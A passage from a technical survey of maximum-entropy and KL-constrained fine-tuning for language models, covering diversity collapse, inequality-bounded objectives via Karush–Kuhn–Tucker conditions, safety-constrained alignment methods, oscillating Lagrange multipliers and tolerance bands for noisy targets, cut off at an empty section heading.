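Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, maximise entropy directly, subject to a minimum for quality. Their method, QEMPO, requires the policy's average reward to be at least R, the average reward of the policy that ordinary KL-penalised training would produce. The solution is exp(λ·r(y))/Z, the tilt of the uniform distribution. A variant, QEMPO-KL, also requires the policy to stay at least as close to the reference model as the ordinary policy does. If a is the multiplier on the reward and b the multiplier on the KL limit, its solution is

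π0(y)^(b/(1+b)) · exp(a·r(y)/(1+b)) / Z

This is the same tilt of a flattened reference model that results from combining an entropy bonus with a KL penalty.

The ordinary policy meets both requirements by construction, so it is a candidate in both problems, and neither exact solution can have lower entropy than it does. Removing the KL limit only adds candidates, so QEMPO's exact solution has at least as much entropy as QEMPO-KL's.

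This guarantee doesn't cover whether people would like the responses, because R is a reward model's average score for an already trained policy, not a measurement of human opinion. If ordinary training has over-optimised the reward model, R includes the inflated part of the score, and QEMPO searches for the most varied way to reach that inflated average.

Pan and colleagues also did not enforce the constraint in their experiments. They set 1/λ to 0.004 by hand instead of solving for the multiplier that gives an average of R, so the entropy guarantee doesn't strictly cover the models they trained. They trained those models on a fixed set of preference pairs, then sampled 16 responses to each MT-Bench question and had GPT-4o score quality out of 10. Each cell gives diversity (averaged over words, meaning and sentence structure), followed by quality.

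| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary training | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

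QEMPO had higher diversity than ordinary training for all four models, and its quality was at least as good. The quality differences for the two larger models were within the spread between runs. On the Llama models, QEMPO-KL was more diverse but had lower quality than ordinary training, and the drop in quality was clear on the larger one. The results were not very sensitive to the multiplier. On the smallest Qwen model, every value of 1/λ from 0.001 to 0.01 gave more diversity than ordinary training with no loss of quality.

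Soft Preference Learning, the main comparison, splits the KL penalty into its two parts and gives each its own coefficient. It maximises

E_π[r] + α·H(π) + β·E_π[ln π0]

and setting α equal to β recovers the ordinary objective. For the largest Llama model it reduced both diversity and quality, while for Qwen2.5-7B it produced the most diversity of any method, at a small cost in quality. Pan and colleagues attribute this instability to the loss of the joint constraint that a KL penalty provides. But the exact solution is proportional to π0^(β/α)·exp(r/α), which is identical to QEMPO-KL's when α = (1 + b)/a and β = b/a. The different results must therefore come from the chosen coefficients or from training, not from the form of the objective.

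QEMPO's training loss is SimPO's loss without the margin or length normalisation. Without length normalisation, SimPO produced long, repetitive text. QEMPO's quality scores show no sign of this problem, perhaps because Pan and colleagues made only one pass through the data at a low learning rate.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, where the policy wrote its own answers during training, the entropy term raised entropy too far and the reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues fixed this by applying the term only to correct answers. The policy was then about as accurate on a single attempt as after ordinary training, but it was more likely to get at least one of many attempts right, particularly on harder problems.

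### Right-or-wrong rewards

If training maximizes only a yes/no reward, infinitely many policies are optimal, because any distribution over passing outputs has a pass rate of 100%, whether it always repeats one answer or uses all of them. Dymetman shows that with a KL penalty, the exact solution approaches one of these policies as the penalty's weight β approaches zero. That policy is the filtered model, which keeps passing outputs in the same relative proportions as the reference model.

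Dymetman treats these proportions as the diversity worth preserving, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues treat them as a bias to remove. Which view is right depends on the reference model, whose proportions are a reasonable default for biographies or proofs but a poor one for random integers.

The filtered model may also be out of reach, because a real language model cannot represent every distribution. Suppose training has to choose between two policies, π and π′, that it can represent. Their distances from the tilt p differ by

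KL(π ‖ p) − KL(π′ ‖ p) = KL(π ‖ π0) − KL(π′ ‖ π0) + λ·(pass rate of π′ − pass rate of π)

As λ grows, even a tiny advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs any loss of diversity. In one of Dymetman's examples, the first policy passes 93% of the time and keeps three passing replies in the same proportions as the reference model. The second passes 98% of the time but gives a single reply 88% of the probability. By the formula above, the second policy scores higher on the training objective once λ exceeds about 15.6, or β falls below about 0.064.

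A moment constraint requires every candidate policy to have the same pass rate, so the last term in this comparison is zero and the policy closest to the reference model is optimal. This helps only if the model can reach the target pass rate with a varied policy.

Dymetman tests the argument on a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. About 35% of the reference model's sequences pass, and the filtered model gives probability to all nine passing sequences. At λ = 5, the trained policy gives 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one token, and by λ = 10 it gives 97% to one of them.

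The restriction on the model explains only part of this collapse, and the final narrowing to a single sequence must come from training. Among the policies the restriction allows, the one that covers the filtered model best passes only 39% of the time, so a restricted model has to give up some variety to be accurate. But it can pass every time while using up to three sequences. At a large λ, the best allowed policy would keep all three, because keeping them in the reference model's proportions is closer to the reference than keeping one.

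### Collapse caused by training

Dymetman's next experiment separated the two causes more clearly by letting the model see both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model exactly. Training from the reference model with a large λ still led to collapse, because the strong early pressure to pass pushed the policy towards one sequence before it could get near the exact solution. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that raising λ gradually would help.

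A developer can check a large model in a similar way by looking for large changes in the relative odds of responses with equal scores, like the repeated sentences in Khalifa and colleagues' PPO runs.

Several methods try to prevent diversity collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the usual objective of maximising expected reward. A KL penalty opposes this pressure but does not remove it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome. Without a KL penalty, this makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so two outcomes with rewards of 0.9 and 1.0 would end up with probabilities of 47% and 53%. A KL penalty can then be used just to keep the policy close to the reference model, because it is no longer needed to counter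 collapse.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) observes that once GRPO finds a solution, it concentrates on it and stops exploring others. The paper's method, DMPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and adds a loss that pulls their relative probabilities towards a target based on their rewards. The loss covers only the responses in the group, so it can preserve a solution that the policy still produces but cannot restore one that has disappeared.

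Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the filtered model as the target and change how training measures the distance to it. Their measure has a setting, α, between 0 and 1. Each response receives a weight of

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

up to a cap, where p is the filtered model. An incorrect response always gets −1. If the policy produces a correct proof a hundred times less often than the filtered model does, the weight before the cap is 99 at α = 0, 9 at α = 0.5 and 0.05 at α = 0.99. A low α therefore strongly reinforces neglected proofs, while an α close to 1 treats all correct proofs almost alike, as basic reinforcement learning does.

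The method was tested on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. Low values of α gave the best chance of finding at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, better than any other method tested. High values gave the best chance of finding one on the first attempt.

Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL divergence matters. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the collapse on KL(π ‖ p), the direction that ordinary training minimises, because it penalises a policy much more for producing wrong outputs than for neglecting right ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the field has overlooked other divergences that could stop accuracy over several attempts from falling while single-attempt accuracy rises. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible model can match the target in either direction, so the shape of the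 target matters more. These positions are compatible, because both directions lead to the same policy if the model can represent the target and training finds it, but Dymetman's small examples show that either condition can fail.

### Variety of wording and variety of meaning

The entropy in these methods measures variety among texts, and two texts can say the same thing. If each text has one meaning, its entropy splits into two parts:

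H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording, given the meaning)

Maximising total entropy can add paraphrases without adding ideas. For example, a model that always compares time to a river, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, has an entropy of 6.9 nats. A model that uses four different comparisons equally often, each in one fixed wording, has an entropy of only 1.4 nats, even though its meaning varies more.

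In GX-Chen and colleagues' tests on open-ended requests, every trained model used more varied phrases than the starting model but had less variety when measured by embeddings. In Pan and colleagues' tests, QEMPO raised the score for variety of meaning by 0.9 to 1.8 points over ordinary training. The score for variety of words rose more than that on three of the four models.

Researchers often report a different quantity, entropy per token. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, Xiao and colleagues' method lowered entropy from 1.05 to 0.79 while average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. These entropy figures are far too small to be totals for texts of that length, so they are presumably averages per token. Multiplying them by length gives a total of roughly 113 nats before and 201 after. Diversity therefore appears to fall when measured per token but rise greatly when measured in total, and neither measure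 shows whether the model expressed more opinions.

Broken responses can also be mistaken for variety. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a comparison of 18 models on 279 prompts, first removes responses that are off-topic, cut off or contain leaked system text. The filter doesn't judge quality. It removed 3.5% of the responses from one older Gemma model and 0.9% from two newer ones. To keep the comparison fair, the study uses only prompts on which every model has at least 30 valid responses.

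For tasks with checkable answers, the chance of at least one success in many attempts is a more practical measure, because paraphrasing the same wrong answer doesn't raise it. For other tasks, a developer can classify responses by meaning and constrain the share of each class. This applies the maximum-entropy method to the variety that users notice, but only for classes the developer has defined.

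### Whether moral reasoning needs variety

Moral dilemmas seem a natural case for methods that preserve diversity, since people can defend more than one answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, expected this and found otherwise. They trained two models on MoReBench, a set of moral problems with detailed marking criteria. FlowRL, the diversity-seeking method, aims for probabilities proportional to the exponential of the reward. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, aims for the highest average reward. These are the average scores for single responses:

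| Problems | Model | Before training | FlowRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world dilemmas | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Real-world dilemmas | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Reasoning within a given moral theory | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Reasoning within a given moral theory | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

DAPO also did best when Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of eight responses. To explain the result, they mapped high-scoring responses to a few problems by meaning. The responses to moral problems lay closer together than those to mathematics problems, where different solution methods earned similar rewards.

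The study shows that a model can score highly on this benchmark without being trained to seek diversity. It doesn't show that DAPO kept as much variety as FlowRL, because an average score doesn't measure repetition. The marking criteria may also explain some of the clustering, since responses required to mention the same considerations tend to resemble one another. The training rewards came from a small judge model that agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of judgements for the real-world dilemmas but only 69% for the moral theories.

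For an assistant that gives each user one piece of advice, the average score may matter most, in which case DAPO would be the better choice. A developer who wants millions of users to encounter more than one defensible view would have to measure how often each view appears, and Zhang and colleagues' scores do not measure this.

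## When the averages are known only as bounds

Developers often have a minimum for an average rather than an exact value. A survey may report that at least 60% of respondents approved of an answer, or a company may require a mean rating of at least 1.5. In *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution*, Ishwar and Moulin suggest that bounds may be more common in applications than exact values. They add that errors in estimated averages can make it hard to verify that any distribution matches a set of exact values. Many more policies satisfy bounds than exact values, so the result depends more on how the method chooses among them.

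### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

With one bound for each feature φᵢ, the problem becomes

minimise KL(p ‖ π0) subject to E_p[φᵢ] ≥ μᵢ for every i

The solution must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend the method of Lagrange multipliers to inequalities:

1. p(y) = π0(y) exp(λ·φ(y)) / Z(λ), the usual exponential tilt.
2. E_p[φᵢ] ≥ μᵢ, so p meets every bound.
3. λᵢ ≥ 0, so no multiplier pushes a feature down.
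4. λᵢ · (E_p[φᵢ] − μᵢ) = 0, so a multiplier is zero unless its bound is tight, meaning that the average is exactly μᵢ.

Condition 3 holds because λᵢ is the rate at which KL divergence rises with the average of φᵢ. If λᵢ were negative, a slightly higher average, which the bound allows, would bring the policy closer to the reference model. Condition 4 holds because a bound has no effect on the solution when the average is strictly above it. For an upper bound, such as "at most 20% of replies may contain a warning", condition 3 becomes λᵢ ≤ 0.

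Any policy that satisfies all four conditions is the closest one to the reference model. Let q be another policy that meets the bounds. The tilt formula and condition 4 give

KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(p ‖ π0) + KL(q ‖ p) + λ·(E_q[φ] − μ)

The last term cannot be negative, so q is further from π0 than p is. With exact targets the last term is zero, which leaves the Pythagorean identity.

Ishwar and Moulin prove the matching result for maximum entropy over continuous distributions, provided that some distribution satisfies every bound with strict inequality. A developer can find λ by maximising the same dual function D(λ) as for exact targets, with the multipliers restricted to non-negative values.

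### What a single bound does

A bound that the reference model already meets changes nothing. In the earlier example with four replies, the reference model's mean score is 1.0, so a requirement of at least 0.8 gives λ = 0 and leaves the model unchanged. Training it to an exact target of 0.8 would make its replies worse.

If the reference model does not satisfy the bound, the solution's mean equals the bound. KL divergence grows as the mean moves away from 1.0, so among means of at least 1.5, the divergence is smallest at 1.5. The multiplier is 0.455 and the divergence is 0.116 nats, the same as for an exact target. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues' method, which sets a minimum reward, would reduce to ordinary KL-penalised training if it minimised KL divergence instead of maximising entropy.

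*Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* mentions a simple bound of this kind, that two outcomes have a combined probability of at least one third. With four outcomes in total, the uniform distribution already gives the pair one half, so the maximum-entropy distribution is uniform. With ten, the uniform distribution gives the pair only one fifth, so the maximum-entropy distribution gives it exactly one third.

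This behaviour is hard to justify for estimation. "At least 1.5" is compatible with any mean from 1.5 to 3 and gives no reason to favour 1.5. A model trained to reproduce the opinions in the survey would express exactly 60% approval, the lowest figure consistent with the report. Jaynes's argument for assuming nothing beyond the data seems to count against the method here, because the solution is the same as if the survey had reported exactly 60%.

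When the bound is an instruction about behaviour, a solution that only just meets it is easier to defend, since it changes the model as little as the instruction allows. The result can still surprise a developer. Suppose half of the reference model's replies pass a safety check and the developer requires at least 90%. One in ten of the solution's replies will fail the check, although raising the pass rate to 99% would add only 0.27 nats to the KL divergence from the reference model.

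### Overshooting with correlated features

With several features, an average can end up well above its bound. Suppose feature 1 measures how warm a reply sounds and feature 2 measures how helpful it is. Under the reference model, both scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The developer requires a mean of at least 0.5 for warmth and at least 1 for helpfulness.

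Tilting a normal distribution shifts its means and leaves its variances and correlations alone. The new means are

m₁ = λ₁ + 0.8λ₂ and m₂ = 0.8λ₁ + λ₂

and the KL divergence is ½(λ₁m₁ + λ₂m₂). Setting λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1 gives means of 0.8 and 1. Both bounds hold, neither multiplier is negative, and the only non-zero multiplier belongs to the tight bound, so this is the solution. The table compares it with two alternatives.

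| Requirement | Mean warmth | Mean helpfulness | λ₁ | λ₂ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 and at least 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exactly 0.5 and exactly 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.83 | 1.67 | 0.625 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.6, and at least 1 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.56 | 1.44 | 0.556 |

In the first row, warmth rises to 0.8 only because helpful replies tend to be warm, and nothing limits this side effect. If the developer raised the helpfulness requirement to 3, mean warmth would rise to 2.4 and the multiplier for warmth would still be zero.

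An average can overshoot its bound only if the features tend to rise together. With a correlation of −0.8, raising either feature lowers the other, so both averages equal their bounds and the solution is the same as for exact targets. Its KL divergence from the original model is also much larger, at 2.85 nats.

Overshooting is harmless if more of the feature is never worse within the range the policy reaches. If feature 1 measured accuracy instead of warmth, for example, exact targets would be the worse choice. The multiplier of −0.83 in the second row means that, between two equally helpful replies, an extra point of accuracy multiplies a reply's odds by 0.43, so the developer would be training the model to be less accurate.

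An upper bound is necessary when a response can have too much of a feature, such as length, warnings, or warmth that turns into flattery. It is also necessary when a score tracks quality only up to a point, like the intent reward that drifted past its threshold when Moskovitz and colleagues set only a minimum. In the example, any upper limit on warmth below 0.8 is tight and changes the solution. A limit above 0.8 doesn't change the solution, but it is still a useful safeguard because the correlation between features may change as the policy moves away from the reference model.

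### Solving the dual for language models

Most research on bounds for language models concerns safety. The usual problem has a helpfulness reward r with a fixed penalty coefficient, and a bound on the average of a safety score g:

maximise E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π0) subject to E_π[g] ≥ μ

The optimal policy is proportional to π0(y) exp(r(y)/β + λg(y)). The helpfulness reward r has a fixed multiplier of 1/β, while the bound on safety g determines its multiplier λ. If training on the reward alone would produce a policy that meets the bound, λ is zero. Removing the reward gives the maximum-entropy problem.

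A bound on average safety allows individual responses to be unsafe. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) begin with a limit on the harm of every possible response, then replace it with a limit on the average because the first limit is hard to enforce with neural networks.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* finds λ before training. The researchers drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, scored them for helpfulness and safety, and solved the dual on those scores to get λ. They then trained the model once on the combined score. One version, MoCAN, uses existing scoring models. The other, PECAN, needs only human comparisons. It trains one model on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the safety comparisons, then uses their log-probabilities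 relative to the reference model as scores.

They tested MoCAN with eight required improvements in safety, from −1.4 points (a permitted decline) to 5.4. The dual predicted the trained models' safety well, and the models nearly met their bounds. Small violations are expected with an edge solution, because a policy trained to meet the bound exactly has no margin for training error. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated multiplier was too large, especially for demanding bounds. All the experiments had a single bound, so they could not show the kind of overshooting seen in the two-feature example.

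The paper also criticises an earlier method for letting the multiplier go negative. By the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, allowing negative values turns a minimum into an exact target. If reward training alone made the model safer than required, a negative multiplier would train it to be less safe, back down to the required level.

Later methods address different weaknesses:

- **Imperfect training.** The best multiplier for the exact solution may not be the best for a real neural network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, therefore train the model, measure its safety, adjust λ and repeat. They prove that the result is close to optimal if the network can closely approximate every policy, and report much better constraint satisfaction in experiments. The cost is several rounds of training.
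- **Memory.** Du and colleagues train two models where most earlier methods needed three. They first apply DPO to helpfulness comparisons, then use the resulting model in place of a reward model while training on harm comparisons.
- **Errors in the scores.** *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) derives bounds on how errors in estimated rewards carry over into the dual problem.
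- **Retraining.** *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) leaves the model's weights alone and applies the thresholds while the model generates text.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that also avoids retraining. LARA converts a limit on average harm into a penalty for each point of harm, which is subtracted from the reward. Average harm under the exact solution never rises as the penalty increases, so a binary search can find the lowest penalty that meets the limit. The system then generates several responses and returns the one with the highest reward after the penalty is subtracted.

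On two 3-billion-parameter models, Lagrange multipliers below the calibrated value broke the limit, while higher ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The calibrated value for the Llama model was 0.6. LARA balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other methods that left the weights unchanged, but Safe RLHF, an older method that retrains the model, did better still.

The result was less clear when GPT-4o-mini judged the Llama model's responses. Its ratings barely changed whether the Lagrange multiplier was zero, 0.6 or 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the high correlation between the judge's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for the method depends on the same kind of scoring models that the method uses to choose responses.

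### Oscillating multipliers

Many methods update the multiplier λ while they train the policy. The multiplier rises as long as the policy violates the bound. By the time the policy meets the bound, the multiplier may be too high, so the policy continues past it. The multiplier then falls, often too far, and the policy violates the bound again.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain why these swings can grow. In the simplest version of the problem, the objective is the product of two numbers, x and y, with one updated to raise the product and the other to lower it. Each pair of simultaneous updates with step size α multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. In problems of this type, the average of the positions across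 all steps can still converge to the solution, but a developer deploys the final model.

A KL penalty dampens the swings, but not always enough for training to settle. In another example, reply A has a reward of 1, reply B has a reward of 0, and the policy must give reply A at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, so the reference model is the solution. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6, standard training never settled. If the policy and multiplier update simultaneously, the swings near the solution shrink only when the step size is below about 0.24.

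Li and colleagues address this by anticipating the next violation. If the violation was 0.3 at the previous step and is 0.1 now, the algorithm updates the multiplier λ as if the violation were 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1, so λ begins to fall before the policy reaches the bound. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, this version met the safety bound, while the result of the standard method was less safe. The researchers chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment shows that the remedy is robust but doesn't measure how common the problem is at ordinary settings.

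Moskovitz and colleagues took simpler precautions. They kept each multiplier within a fixed range and used little momentum in its updates, because momentum left multipliers high for too long after the policy had met its constraints. Another option is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation. The penalty acts immediately, so less depends on how quickly λ adjusts. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) compares the augmented and standard Lagrangian methods for constraints on individual training examples instead of averages. Violations among the worst cases were 2.50 in the best augmented run and 3.54 in the best standard run. The augmented method was also less sensitive to the step size for λ. Its score for ranking quality stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 across a hundredfold range of step sizes, whereas the standard method's score fell from 0.71 to 0.49 as the step size shrank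 from 1 to 0.001.

### Alternatives to the edge solution

None of these methods changes the solution, which still stops at the edge when the bound is tight. A developer who wants an estimate could instead average over plausible values of the mean. In the four-reply example, if means of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 are equally plausible, averaging the three tilts gives the replies probabilities of 11.7%, 18.0%, 28.7% and 41.5%, with a mean of 2.0. The top reply is nearly twice as likely as under the edge solution, which gives it 22.2%. The drawback is that the developer has to judge which means are plausible, because the bound doesn't provide that information.

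Planning for the worst case avoids that judgement, but the answer depends on what counts as the worst case. In Grünwald and Dawid's forecasting game, the edge solution is the safest forecast. If the true mean is m, the edge solution's expected improvement over the reference model is 0.455m − 0.566 nats. Among the means the bound allows, this is lowest at m = 1.5, so the guarantee for an exact target of 1.5 also holds for the bound. Ishwar and Moulin cite the equivalent result for data compression, where the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case length of the compressed data. This guarantee is the best defence of the edge solution as an estimate, because it does not require believing that the mean is 1.5.

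A forecaster might care more about regret, meaning the shortfall compared with someone who knew the true mean and used the matching tilt. The edge solution has a regret of 1.50 nats if the true mean is 3. The tilt with the smallest worst-case regret has λ = 1.46 and a mean of 2.44, and its regret never exceeds 0.52 nats. Both criteria guard against the worst case under the same bound, but the means they select differ by almost a full point.

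For a policy, the developer can simply build in a margin. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, enforce their constraints with logarithmic barriers, which become steeper as an average approaches its bound. Applied to the four-reply example, a barrier would mean minimising

KL(p ‖ π0) − t · ln(E_p[φ] − 1.5)

The solution has a mean of 1.67 with t = 0.1 and 1.52 with t = 0.01. Chittepu and colleagues suggest another kind of margin, which is to recalculate the multiplier on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and use one of the higher values, in case real prompts differ from the calibration set. The developer decides how cautious to be in both cases.

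If a higher average is always better, the developer can include the feature directly in the reward, rather than use a margin, and keep the bound as a minimum. The policy then exceeds the bound whenever the improvement is worth the KL divergence.

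## When the measured averages are noisy

A survey of 100 users gives a slightly different average from a survey of a million. The exact maximum-entropy solution matches the measured average, μ̂, so it also reproduces any difference between μ̂ and the true average, μ.

### How an error in the target reaches the policy

The average of φ under the exponential tilt rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of φ under the tilt. A small error in the target therefore changes the multiplier by

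Δλ ≈ Δμ / variance

or, with several features, by Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the features' covariance matrix under the tilt. The policy ends up about (Δμ)²/(2 · variance) nats from the one that the true average would give.

In the earlier example with four replies scoring 0 to 3, suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The average of 100 ratings then has a standard error of 0.1. The table shows the effect of an error of that size.

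| True average | Correct λ | Variance of the score | Change in λ | KL divergence from the correct policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.455 | 1.15 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 2.0 | 0.913 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 2.5 | 1.562 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.009 |

The approximation fails near the maximum score. At a true average of 2.9, the correct λ is 3.04. An error of −0.1 lowers it to 2.39, while an error of +0.1 puts the target at exactly 3 and makes λ infinite. The policy changes less than λ, since the best reply already has 91% of the probability at 2.9, but the +0.1 error reduces the probability of the other three replies to zero.

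No solution exists if the measured average exceeds 3. This can happen if, for example, raters use a scale of 0 to 5 and the best reply's long-run average is 3, or if a company adds random noise to protect privacy. With a true average of 2.9 and a standard error of 0.1, the measured average exceeds 3 about one time in six.

Errors in the target increase the solution's KL divergence from π0 on average, even if they are as likely to be positive as negative. The divergence is a convex function of the target, so an error away from the reference average adds more divergence than an equal error towards it removes. In *Estimation Bias in Maximum Entropy Models*, Macke, Murray and Latham (2013) calculated the corresponding loss of entropy for models of nerve-cell activity. With k features and n observations, the fitted entropy is too low by about k/(2n) nats, provided that the data come from a distribution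 of the fitted form. When they don't, the loss can be larger, up to about four times as large in the simulations. The same formula gives the average excess divergence from a non-uniform π0, which is 0.005 nats for one feature and 100 ratings, and 0.25 nats for 50 features measured on the same 100 ratings.

### Overlapping features

Nearly redundant features make the inverse covariance matrix very large in some directions. For example, two reward models' scores might each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. If both targets are 0.1 too high, each multiplier rises by only 0.05. If one target is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the multipliers change by +10 and −10, and the policy ends up about 1 nat from the correct one. The change is this large because the policy must produce more replies that one reward model scores high and the other scores low, and such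 replies are rare.

How likely this is depends on whether the two averages come from the same sample. If both come from the same 100 responses, their errors are almost equal, and the expected damage is the usual 2/(2 × 100) = 0.01 nats. With separate samples of 100, the errors are independent and the expected damage is about 0.5 nats. A developer who combines figures from different surveys should therefore be wary of features that measure nearly the same thing.

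Separate samples can also produce impossible targets like the earlier pair for drug doses and warnings. If the true shares are 20% for replies that mention a dose and 19% for those that also give a warning, two separate samples of 100 would put the second share above the first about 40% of the time. (A correct target can also look impossible if the developer has too few samples of the model's own outputs, as Smith and colleagues found.)

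### Tolerance bands and squared penalties

A tolerance band replaces the exact target with a range:

μ̂ − b ≤ E_p[φ] ≤ μ̂ + b

Finding the closest policy now means choosing a target t in that range and solving the exact problem for it. The divergence for a given t is the maximum of the dual, so the problem is

min over t of max over λ of { λ·t − ln Z(λ) }

The expression is linear in t and concave in λ, so the minimum and maximum can change places. For a fixed λ, the best t is the lower end of the band if λ is positive and the upper end if λ is negative. In both cases λ·t becomes λ·μ̂ − b|λ|, so the developer has to maximise

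λ·μ̂ − ln Z(λ) − b|λ|

The band has become an absolute-value penalty on the multiplier. With several features, each has its own band and its own penalty.

A softer alternative lets the policy miss the target by any amount, at a price:

minimise KL(p ‖ π0) + (E_p[φ] − μ̂)² / (2s)

The same steps give t = μ̂ − sλ, and the dual penalty becomes sλ²/2. This is Smith and colleagues' relax loss on a different scale.

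The two penalties behave differently near λ = 0. At zero, the slope of the unpenalised dual is the gap between the measured average and the reference model's average. If that gap is no larger than b, the absolute-value penalty outweighs it and λ stays at exactly zero. In the original problem, this means the reference model already lies inside the band, so the closest policy is the reference model itself. The quadratic penalty is flat at zero, so any nonzero gap moves λ away from zero and produces some training.

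The next table shows the four-reply example with a measured average of 1.5 and a band of two standard errors on each side.

| Ratings | Band | Mean score of the solution | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 to 2.13 | 1.00 (unchanged) | 0 |
| 100 | 1.30 to 1.70 | 1.30 | 0.280 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 to 1.56 | 1.44 | 0.400 |
| 10,000 | 1.48 to 1.52 | 1.48 | 0.438 |

When the band excludes the reference average, the solution sits on the edge nearer to that average, as with a one-sided bound. Bands therefore remove some of the noise by making the policy move too little on average. With 10 ratings, the developer ignores the feedback collected, even though the evidence still favours a mean above 1.0.

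A symmetric error band is cautious for some features but not for others. Suppose a survey finds that users want a warning in 90% of replies about drug doses, give or take 10 points, and the model gives one in 80%. The symmetric band, from 80% to 100%, would leave the model unchanged, although more warnings would be safer. The developer could instead use a band from 90% to 100%, so that training raises the rate to 90% and no further.

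Before training, the recommendation system in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* drops topic combinations that have little user feedback, which has the same effect as giving them infinitely wide bands.

### Tests on text classification

Sanjeev Khudanpur suggested bands of this kind in 1995, but apparently no one tested them on language tasks until Kazama and Tsujii used them to sort documents by topic in *Evaluation and Extension of Maximum Entropy Models with Inequality Constraints* (2003). Their longer paper, *Maximum Entropy Models with Inequality Constraints* (2005), explains the motivation with the example of a word that never occurs in the training documents of some category. An exact constraint gives that combination of word and category a probability of zero and a multiplier of minus infinity, based only on a small sample.

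The method gives each feature two non-negative multipliers, one for each edge of the band. At most one of them can be non-zero. If the average falls strictly inside the band, both are zero and the method discards the feature. Because one feature's constraint can make another's unnecessary, the method solves for all the multipliers together.

The tests used Reuters news stories and abstracts of medical papers. The scores below, out of 100, combine precision and recall on held-out documents.

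| Method | News stories | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact constraints, rare features dropped | 86.4 | 58.4 |
| Quadratic penalty, rare features dropped | 87.0 | 59.2 |
| Bands | 87.4 | 61.2 |
| Bands with a quadratic penalty beyond the edge | 87.6 | 61.2 |

On the medical abstracts, bands kept about 1,260 of 116,000 features per category, a quarter as many as the best quadratic version did. On the news data, the best band was about 10⁻¹⁵ wide, far too narrow to allow for sampling error, so something else about the method or its training probably produced the gain. Kazama and Tsujii also tried widths based on each feature's estimated reliability and found no advantage over a single width for all features.

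The developer of these classifiers had labelled examples, and so could choose the band width by checking accuracy on a separate set of documents. Someone who has only an average can't run that check and needs a rule for choosing the width.

### How wide the band should be

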